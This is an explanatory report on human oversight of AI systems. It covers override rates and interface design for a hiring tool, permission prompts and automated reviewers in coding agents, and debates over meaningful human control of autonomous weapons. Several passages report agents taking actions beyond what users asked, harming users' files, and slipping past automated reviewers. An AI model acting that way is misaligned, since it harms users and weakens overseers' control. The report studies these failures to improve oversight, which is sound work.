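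A sample of all 8,500 is a poor way to look for wrongful rejections. Between 2,500 and 4,000 of the unread applications are rejections, depending on which applications go to recruiters. At the lower figure, a sample of 300 would include only about 88 rejections. If 1% of rejections were wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrongful rejection in that sample would be about 59%. An officer who cares most about rejected applicants would do better to draw all 300 from the rejections.

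Small groups need their own samples too. If there were 100 career changers among the 8,500, the general sample would probably include only three or four. But if the tool misjudged 40 of the 100, checking a random ten of the 100 would give a better than 99% chance of finding a mistake. The officer has to suspect a problem with a group before deciding to sample it, so it helps to ask recruiters and engineers where they think the tool is weak.

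### An override rate with a limit

Sampling covers the applications that recruiters don't see. For the 1,500 they do see, the officer can monitor the override rate. Risk officers call such a figure a risk indicator. It is meant to show that a control may be weakening before the harm becomes obvious, and it needs a limit beyond which somebody has to act.

The limit should come from evidence about the task. Suppose that in a trial with ten minutes for each application, recruiters changed 25% of the tool's results. With 1,500 reviews a month, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than about two percentage points, so a fall to 15% would mean that something had changed. The officer might propose these limits:

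| Monthly override rate | Response |
|---|---|
| 15% to 35% | The head of recruitment records the figure |
| 10% to just under 15%, or just over 35% to 45% | The head of recruitment explains the change to the risk officer within a week |
| Below 10% or above 45% | The tool holds all rejections while the risk officer and the engineer investigate, and the board committee receives a report |

The override rate has an upper and a lower limit because a high rate can be as worrying as a low one. Recruiters may be changing few results because they have stopped reading, or because the vendor has improved the tool. They may be changing many because the tool has developed a fault, or because they no longer trust it. A rate outside the limits starts an investigation, but it is harder to say whether an override rate can ever show that review works. The control also depends on the risk officer having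 the standing that banks expect of a challenger, because if the head of recruitment can refuse to hold the rejections, a breach of the limit only produces a report.

An average can hide a recruiter who approves almost everything. If five recruiters each review 300 applications, and four change 30% of the results while the fifth changes 5%, the overall rate is 25%. The officer should therefore also check each recruiter's rate, with wider limits because a rate based on 300 reviews can vary by about five percentage points by chance. Recruiters who know the limits could stay within them by changing results arbitrarily, so the officer would also need to repeat the test with planted errors from time to time.

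## How do product teams design the human's part?

In setting limits, the risk officer assumes that the override rate shows what recruiters think of the tool's results, but the rate also depends on the screen they use. If a recruiter can confirm a rejection with one click but must fill in four fields to reverse it, a low rate may only mean that recruiters were busy that month. Designers and product managers choose what the reviewer sees and in what order, what happens by default, how much effort an override takes and how much time the reviewer has. These choices can make a formal right to override useful or nearly worthless.

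### One application on the screen

Displaying a hiring tool's score above the CV can cause automation bias, where the recruiter relies too heavily on the tool. If the score appears only after the recruiter has formed a view, they can compare the two opinions. Product teams need to take the same care with the tool's reasons, because a recruiter who sees a highlighted employment gap may concentrate on it and overlook something the tool missed.

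The default is what happens if the recruiter does nothing. If the tool sends pending rejections after five days, applicants whose cases nobody reviewed in a busy week lose any chance of an override. If it holds the rejections for review, the employer gets a backlog, which is inconvenient but visible.

The lawyer wants a short explanation of every outcome. If the product team requires one only when a recruiter changes the tool's result, agreeing with the tool becomes quicker than disagreeing. Requiring an explanation either way removes that difference, though recruiters may start pasting the same sentence into every file.

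Managers decide how much time recruiters have, but the screen's design affects how recruiters use that time. A counter showing 63 unread files could lead a recruiter to spend three minutes on a file instead of ten. A button for setting a hard case aside lets the recruiter think it over or ask the hiring manager.

### Checking 82 marks in twenty minutes

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran co-design workshops, in which potential users help design a product, to learn what overseers would want from an interface. The 12 participants were split into four groups of three, with two groups from computer science and two from psychology. All had graded student work, but they had little or no experience of using AI for it.

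Each group met twice, for two hours each time. In the first session, participants received 82 test answers that an OpenAI model had already marked, and had 20 minutes to check the marks, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed how they had approached the task and what they needed. In the second session, each group made a paper mock-up of a better interface.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient and impossible to finish. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant who focused on students the AI might have failed unfairly had a better experience than the rest of the group.

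The mock-ups were meant to stop users from marking everything again. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example by how certain the AI was. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from correcting them.

Faas and colleagues interpreted the results with work design theory, a part of organisational psychology that studies how a job's content and organisation affect the people who do it. It covers, for example, the effects of variety, feedback and the authority to decide how to do the work. The researchers used the SMART model, which names five characteristics of good work, and derived twelve considerations for designers. The last column of this table applies them to the recruiters.

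| Characteristic | What designers should consider | Possible use on the recruiters' screen |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution | Mix different jobs in the queue, and mark cases where a recruiter's view is likely to matter most |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | Show where the tool is weak and what happened after earlier overrides |
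| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | Let recruiters postpone a case or sort the queue |
| Relational | Relationship to peers, to the people affected and to the AI | Let recruiters ask a colleague for a second opinion |
| Tolerable | No overload; no conflict between the human's role and the AI's | Set a daily load that allows ten minutes per case, and state who makes the final decision |

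Some of these considerations conflict. One group made the AI a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared, and another added a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance. Such features might make dull work more pleasant, but Faas and colleagues warn that they could also lead to bias and over-reliance. A screen also cannot provide everything in the model, such as managers who accept overrides.

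The workshops are good evidence of how people can misunderstand an oversight task when they first encounter it. They are much weaker evidence for the remedies, because they recorded what participants experienced and wanted but did not measure how many marking errors participants caught with different designs.

Removing the accept button would also cause trouble for the employer's lawyer. The change suits Article 14 of the AI Act because it makes clear that the overseer's job is to look for faults in the system. But the UK data protection regulator's criteria require a person to take part in every decision, and the lawyer can't show that anyone did without a recorded decision on each file. The product team could build two screens. One would require recruiters to decide on each of the 1,500 applications sent to them, and the other, without accept buttons, would help them look for patterns in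 the other 8,500.

### Permission requests in coding agents

AI companies have far more data on a similar design problem. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write software and take actions such as running commands or changing files. Before some of these actions, they stop and ask the user for permission. The user can refuse, and may have to decide hundreds of times a day.

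The company that makes an agent decides how often the agent asks for approval. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing abilities. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative".

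Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Many users also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". That rule lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

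Users oversee AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between stops), compared with 5% for new users.

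Independent surveys suggest that many approvals involve little checking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

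### Trust or inattention?

Frequent approval may be sensible when an agent mostly asks about harmless things. Users may learn which actions are safe, stop checking those and step in when something looks wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, and Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that experienced users weren't necessarily giving up oversight. It also noted that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do object when a request is worth thinking about.

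Repeated approval may also mean that users have stopped paying attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who reached the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything". Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

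Developers who know the risks don't seem to review agents' actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

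By August 2026, Anthropic also thought that many users were approving prompts by reflex. It had arranged a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database is at stake. Those who saw 50 prompts before the dangerous one may also have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster.

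The approval rate alone can't show how well a user catches dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only those ten approves 99%. A user who approves every safe request and catches dangerous ones at the testers' rate stops only one or two of the ten and approves about 99.9%. The two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point.

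Other data could separate the two readings:

| Data | Expected if trust is justified | Expected if users are inattentive |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of planted dangerous requests in users' own projects | Frequent, even late in a session | Rare, and rarer as requests accumulate |
| Time spent on each request | Longer for risky or unfamiliar actions | Short for almost everything |
| Harm from approved actions | Rare, and hard to foresee from the request | Often foreseeable from the request |
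| Timing of interruptions | Mostly before damage occurs | Mostly afterwards |

Yan (2026) found that the design of the request matters too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action approved 40% of their requests for these seven. When an automated check handled some of the other actions, people approved 46%. A third group, who had first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action, approved 67% of the requests they saw.

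People in this last group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. The comparison is imperfect because they saw only requests that their rules hadn't already settled. Even so, the results suggest that an approval rate depends partly on the interface and is a poor measure of trust in the agent.

On this evidence, inattention seems the better explanation for why users approve dangerous requests. They may still be right to trust the agent with routine work.

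### Fewer questions for the user

Both companies responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In April 2026, OpenAI released a mode in which a second AI agent reviews actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The second agent approves 713 of them and refuses seven. Codex then finds a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and asks the user about the other three.

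Anthropic made a similar automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In the company's test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to use, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the two groups of users.

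These results favour automated review over the approvals that users actually give, but they don't show that it beats careful human review. An earlier version of the automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic said it was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

The employer's product team can't simply copy this solution. A second AI system might catch some of the recruitment tool's faulty scores, but it wouldn't count as human involvement in a rejection or replace the people the AI Act requires. But the team can reduce the number of requests, as the engineer's routing rule already does. A person who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to read each one, but may know less about what the system does between requests.

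### When a pause counts as a cost

A product team that judges its work by speed and completion rates will count review as friction, something that slows the user down. Anthropic reports that customers using the automated mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). This figure doesn't measure the quality of those changes, and the customers who adopted the mode may already have differed from the others.

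Friction can also make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues argue that users who tire of prompts switch off the restrictions, write rules that are too broad or approve commands they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this argument with 290 reports of agents harming files. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed too little, for example a command but not its effect on their files.

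But safety sometimes requires a pause, and the benefit of a pause is harder to measure than the disruption. Trębacz and colleagues track delays, approvals, refusals and user overrides in everyday use, but they test safety mostly on artificial cases because ordinary use includes too few dangerous actions. A product manager can therefore see every day how pauses disrupt work, but may see their benefit only in a test or after an accident.

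Different departments may see different problems with approval prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated the prompts, but that skipping them altogether was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. One engineer built a compromise in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

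Product teams have to decide where an agent should pause for human approval. In the scientific computing system described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory, since such a change could alter the agents' own permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends fixing the boundary first if too many mundane actions need review.

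Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if they can't. In the recruitment tool, the pause therefore belongs before the rejection email, not before a change to the order of the queue. The product team also needs a measure that rewards recruiters for pausing, such as how many planted errors each one catches. If the team tracks only applications per hour, a recruiter who confirms 300 rejections in an hour will look like the best one, even though that recruiter probably catches the fewest errors.

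### Fifty hours for a first judgement

The product team could add one more pause, before the score appears. The recruiter reads the application, records whether the applicant seems suitable and gives a reason in one line. Only then does the screen show the tool's score and its reasons, and the recruiter makes the final decision. If recording the judgement takes two minutes, the cost for 1,500 applications is:

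1,500 × 2 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

This takes 50 of the recruiters' 360 hours a month, or about 14%, and lets the employer find out what the recruiters thought before the tool could influence them.

Suppose the recruiters' first judgement differs from the tool's in 450 cases. After seeing the score, they keep their own view in 150 and switch to the tool's in 300. The override rate is 10%, which requires an explanation under the risk officer's limits. The head of recruitment doesn't have to guess at one, because the first judgements show which 300 cases the recruiters switched on. A colleague who sees neither answer can read a sample of those applications. If the colleague mostly agrees with the recruiters' first view, the recruiters are relying on the tool too much. If the colleague mostly agrees with the tool, switching was usually reasonable, at least by the standard of a second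 recruiter.

Lawyers and engineers can use the same record. Lawyers get timestamped evidence that a person assessed the applicant before the rejection. Engineers get human judgements that the score hasn't influenced, which are better for estimating how often recruiters are wrong.

The procedure has two drawbacks. Recruiters in a hurry could enter "unsuitable" every time and wait for the score, so the product team should check whether first judgements vary and how long they take. The procedure also asks recruiters to repeat the AI's work, which participants in the grading workshops found very frustrating. Recruiters have much more time for each case, though, and a person is supposed to take part in each rejection, so the repetition has a purpose here. The team should explain that purpose on the screen and show recruiters from time to time which of their disagreements turned out to matter.

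The first judgements also add 50 hours to the workload. Reading the 1,500 applications for ten minutes each takes 250 hours, which brings the total to 300. The risk officer's random sample of 300 unread applications takes another 50. In a month when the officer also mixes in 50 applications with planted errors, these take 12 minutes each, or ten hours. That uses all 360 available hours, leaving no time for sick leave or for an application that needs half an hour.

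## What does "meaningful human control" mean to the professions that work on weapons?

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand about weapons that choose their own targets. A soldier supervising one may have only seconds to act, or no radio link to it, and a mistake can kill someone. The AI Act doesn't cover these weapons because it excludes systems used only for military purposes, and no treaty defines the phrase. But campaigners, diplomats, philosophers and engineers have worked with it for more than a decade, so it has a longer history than the Act's "effective" oversight.

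### A phrase that campaigners left open

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 text by Article 36, a London-based campaign group. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

Three years later, Heather Roff, a politics researcher, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the idea to UN delegates in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Their first premise is that it is widely considered unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Their second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no real control either.

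They leave open how much control a person needs beyond pressing the button. In their view, "meaningful" mainly signals that states and others still have to define the concept together, and the answer will be partly political. They do suggest what increases human control over a technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context.
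- A person acts in time and can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Engineers could work on the first of these, interface designers on the second, commanders on the third and lawyers on the last, which may be one reason the phrase appealed to so many professions. But Roff and Moyes write that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system could make the intervention. Nobody can react in picoseconds, so even this account, which comes partly from a campaign group, lets a machine exercise some of the control.

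They also ask what people should control. Article 36 wanted control over "individual attacks", a unit taken from the law of war, but others have applied the phrase to the technology or to the wider situation. Calvert finds that people agree on the basic elements but have developed them differently. One framework focuses on the weapon's operator. Merel Ekelhof argues that military control is spread across many people, some of whom never touch the weapon. A third approach offers three policies: confining the weapon to a set operational "box", giving a human control of every critical event, or having a human monitor the weapon throughout.

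Some of the disagreement is about why control matters. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) identifies five common purposes: making weapons safer and more precise, keeping somebody answerable, respecting morality and human dignity, giving citizens a say, and keeping institutions stable. Davidovic argues that people must state their purpose before deciding how to organise control. For example, a machine that made fewer targeting errors than soldiers would weaken the case for a human decision if the purpose is precision, but not if it is dignity, because then the objection is to a machine deciding to kill a person.

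### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different phrase. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive therefore regulates autonomous weapons without banning them.

On a plain reading, "judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control". A commander who studies the terrain, decides that an autonomous weapon is suitable and launches it has exercised judgment, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. A campaigner who wants control over each attack would ask what the commander knew about the specific targets and whether anyone could have intervened. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum that applies to every weapon. A military lawyer may value that flexibility, because a system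 that shoots down incoming missiles gives people less time to think than one that hunts for tanks.

Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the directive tells designers what to make possible but doesn't guarantee that users will do it.

Diplomats have tried to combine the two formulas. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by the chair of the UN talks. The phrase includes the noun each side prefers, and "context-appropriate" leaves open how much judgement and control is required.

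### Where the UN talks stood at the end of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting rules before deciding whether they would be binding.

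As chair of the group, the Netherlands produced a "rolling text" and revised it from 2024 onwards. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported using it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*. The draft included measures to help users understand how a weapon functions. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed these measures and called such understanding a key component of meaningful human control.

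The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target and cause death without a human operator intervening. The group's earlier *Rolling text* (2025) had required a "functionally integrated combination". The chair said the new wording meant the same but avoided "terminology that may be understood differently by different delegations".

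The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the old and new wordings mean the same thing. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), he describes a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. Under the new wording, a sensor in a network might count as part of the weapon just because it can contribute to choosing a target, and states might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. The chair had settled a disagreement about wording by choosing looser terms, and an engineer who has to list a weapon's components would now find the definition harder to apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cared more about keeping the draft's definition broad, and in an August working paper (2026) it had urged states not to weaken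 the definition or reduce its scope.

On 21 November the CCW's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked agreement. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and also raised procedural objections. Most participating governments thought the laws of war weren't written for automated targeting, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

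The conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether the instrument would bind states. At the end of 2026 there was therefore an agreed description of the weapons but no agreed legal duty to control them. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

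### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and moral responsibility, and proposed two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains both.

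The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A thermometer tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature and isn't affected by humidity. Someone who changes jobs only when the new salary is higher tracks money rather than how interesting the work is.

Suppose a drone circles an area, looks for a certain radar signal and dives at the source. If the enemy puts the radar on the roof of a hospital, the drone's commander has a strong reason not to attack, but the drone tracks only the signal and would attack anyway. If the commander sends the drone only to a stretch of sea where every such radar is on a warship, the commander and the drone together may still meet the condition, because people considered the relevant reasons when they chose the place.

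The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and that its behaviour, abilities and possible effects can be traced to that understanding. An officer who knows that the drone will attack any matching signal and cannot be recalled could meet this condition. If the officer wrongly believes there is a recall button, he or she could not meet it, but the drone's designer still might.

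A weapon can pass one test and fail the other. If the officer understands that the drone can't recognise a hospital, somebody is responsible for the system, but it doesn't track the right reasons. A weapon might also respond well to moral reasons without anybody understanding how, and then no one could properly answer for it.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack. The philosophers differ here from campaigners who want control over individual attacks, and from the UK data protection regulator, which expects human involvement in every decision about a person. Approval alone isn't enough either, because a soldier who approves every target within a few seconds, without understanding the system, satisfies the wording of a human-in-the-loop rule but does nothing to meet the tracing condition.

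### Four properties for engineers

An engineer can't easily write a test for "responds to relevant moral reasons", because someone first has to decide whose reasons count and how the system would detect them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology therefore looked for intermediate steps. The group, from engineering, computer science, philosophy of technology, ethnography and design, derived four properties and illustrated them with automated cars and a hiring tool that scores video interviews.

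1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stays within it. Carmakers already define an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which automated driving may operate. The Delft version adds what the system ought and ought not to do. For the hiring tool, it could include the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in how they present themselves.
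2. People and AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. If a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. In hiring, employers, applicants and the software need to share an idea of what "competence" means for the job.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. A manager who signs off on the tool's recommendations without really assessing anyone has the authority but may not have the ability.
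4. The AI's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who know that they are morally responsible. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know it at the time, and anyone investigating an outcome should be able to find the decisions that led to it.

The third property comes closest to a formula. Nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability:

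responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

In the hypothetical employer's project, recruiters can't realistically correct the 8,500 decisions that the tool makes without them, so they shouldn't be responsible for those results. Responsibility has to lie with somebody who can change the threshold, the staffing or the tool.

Engineers gained a way to connect a philosophical idea with methods they already use. They can use geofencing to keep a drone inside a permitted area, or model other limits on flight envelope protection, which stops an aircraft's pilot from making dangerous commands. Decision logs can support the fourth property. This property demands more than the original tracing condition, as the researchers acknowledge, because others must be able to inspect the link to a human decision.

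The translation doesn't specify how much of each property is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and say they don't immediately produce design guidelines. They also expect the limits of the moral domain to stay blurred, since people disagree about morality and much of it is hard to measure. An engineer can show that a drone stayed within a set of coordinates, but those coordinates may still include things it shouldn't attack. The examples also moved from weapons to cars and hiring, where the laws of war don't apply.

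A system could meet the philosophical conditions for meaningful control and still do terrible things, because such control enables people to act on their responsibility but doesn't stop them from deliberately using the system unethically. A campaigner who hoped the phrase would restrict killing might find this a serious loss, while a philosopher interested in responsibility would see it as a limit of the concept.

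### Weekly meetings in Delft

Five postdoctoral researchers from different fields worked on meaningful human control at AiTech, a Delft research institute. They held weekly "agora" discussions that anyone could join. David Abbink, the institute's scientific director, says in TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) that they first had to work hard to integrate each other's methods, and that a joint paper took three years.

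This looks like a trading zone in Galison's sense. "Moral operational design domain" sounds like a term from one, since it adds a philosopher's adjective to a car engineer's phrase. But the evidence comes from the programme's leaders, speaking to their own university's news service. They describe the meetings as a success and don't report what the postdocs argued about, who gave way or whether any of them still reads the term differently. Notes from the meetings, or interviews with the five, would be better evidence.

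The programme also has clearer results on language than on working systems. Abbink said in 2023 that researchers, in Delft and worldwide, hadn't yet translated the properties into practical system design. They planned experiments to test whether changing tasks, technology and organisations would alter people's experience of responsibility. Two years later Calvert, also at Delft, still found that the concept gave too little explicit guidance for practice. Work on automated driving has progressed further, and Calvert and colleagues have developed a model that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert.

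The group's driving simulations make the third property look more urgent. People still held the driver responsible even when they knew it was unreasonable to do so. Abbink calls such a driver a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame when automation fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who supervises a weapon without time to stop it could be in the same position.

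### Twelve experts and eight machines

The Delft researchers worked towards a common vocabulary among themselves. In a later study, *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince examined how much of a common vocabulary experts already share. Between March and May 2024, they interviewed 12 people from Australia and the Netherlands, each with more than ten years' experience. Three worked in philosophy, four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, and one in the military.

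The interviews lasted two hours and used the repertory grid technique, which psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s to find out how individuals see a subject. It lets people use their own terms instead of answering a researcher's list of questions. Participants first practised by comparing animals. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, someone might say that the cat and dog are suitable as pets and the elephant isn't. "Suitable as a pet" and "not suitable as a pet" then become the ends of a scale, which the researchers call a construct.

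They then did the same with eight systems, three at a time, thinking about control:

- an ordinary car with a human driver;
- a Reaper drone, which two trained operators fly remotely;
- an anti-radar drone that nobody can contact after launch;
- a hypothetical mini-drone that finds a person by face recognition and kills them;
- a general-purpose robot that takes written instructions through a language model;
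- a robot "teammate" that takes initiative, like the one in a *Terminator* film;
- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which attacked centrifuges for enriching uranium;
- an AI agent that spreads false stories on social media and learns to persuade people.

Each participant rated all eight systems from 1 to 5 on every construct they had produced. The researchers added one construct, which ran from morally permissible to morally wrong.

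The 12 experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers grouped 111 of these by hand into 17 shared constructs, each raised by at least two people. Another 26 came from only one person each, and the researchers set aside 19 as unclear. To measure how differently people applied each shared construct, they calculated how much the ratings of each system varied on it, then averaged the result over the eight systems.

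| Shared construct | Ends of the scale | Times raised | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to high | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Non-kinetic to kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous to "set and forget" | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual to physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard to easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop to out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
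| Lethality | Non-lethal to lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive to sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Limited to much training needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part of the team or not | 3 | 2.1 |

The timing of control is perhaps the most useful point of agreement. Experts raised it often and rated the systems similarly on it, so they could probably discuss when a person controls a weapon without much confusion. They mentioned autonomy most often but applied it less consistently, which is a concern for anyone writing a rule that depends on a weapon's "level of autonomy". The figure for team membership is striking but is based on only three mentions.

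The experts' vocabularies had little in common. No construct came up in all 12 interviews. The researchers compared each pair of experts on a scale from 0 (no shared constructs) to 1 (identical sets), and the average was about 0.18. They couldn't say whether this was unusually low, because they knew of no other repertory grid study that had used the measure. Some variety was inevitable, since the method asks people to think of differences.

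But the experts tended to see the same systems as similar, even when they explained the similarity differently. A statistical analysis of the ratings put the two drones that nobody controls after launch in one group, and the language-model robot and the robot teammate in another. The virus and the persuasive agent were also fairly close. So people might agree that two weapons belong under the same rule without agreeing on why.

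Moral judgments varied widely. On average, the experts rated the persuasive agent as the most wrong and the face-recognition drone as the next worst. "You cannot mess with someone's brain!" one said of the persuasive agent. Some thought unreliable face recognition made the mini-drone highly immoral, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the anti-radar drone. They also disagreed about the language-model robot and the teammate. Some thought working closely with such a robot kept humans involved, while others worried that people could give it far too broad instructions. The experts often wanted to know more before judging, such as how the software had been tested.

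These results are good evidence that specialists can talk past one another about human control, but weak evidence that whole professions do. The analysis pools all 12 experts and doesn't compare the engineers with the philosophers. Even if it did, a group of three or four would be too small to separate a profession's view from a person's, and the single military participant can't represent armed forces. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may differ strongly from others in the same field.

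The listed fields did not include law, although lawyers decide whether a state may use a weapon. A lawyer might have raised distinction, the duty to tell combatants from civilians, or asked who would answer for an unlawful attack. The researchers turned most of the shared constructs into a map of design choices. For example, it links a need for secrecy to fewer radio signals, and therefore to more autonomy. The map could help a design team, but it lacks lawyers' input, and the researchers didn't test whether it helps teams understand each other better.

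### The two lifecycles of military AI

While preparing a joint event for UN consultations in Geneva, a lawyer, an engineer and two scholars of politics also found that they used the word "lifecycle" differently (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, 2026).

Engineers see a lifecycle as a sequence of stages: planning, design, development, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning. Some activities repeat within a stage, but the system as a whole moves forward. Teams use the sequence to know when to test, when to check compliance and who has to approve the next step.

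Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often use "meaningful human control" to mean a continuing process in which technology, institutions, law and politics affect one another. In this view, responsibility develops through the relationships among engineers, commanders, operators, procurement officials and others, including the people the system affects, rather than at a single stage.

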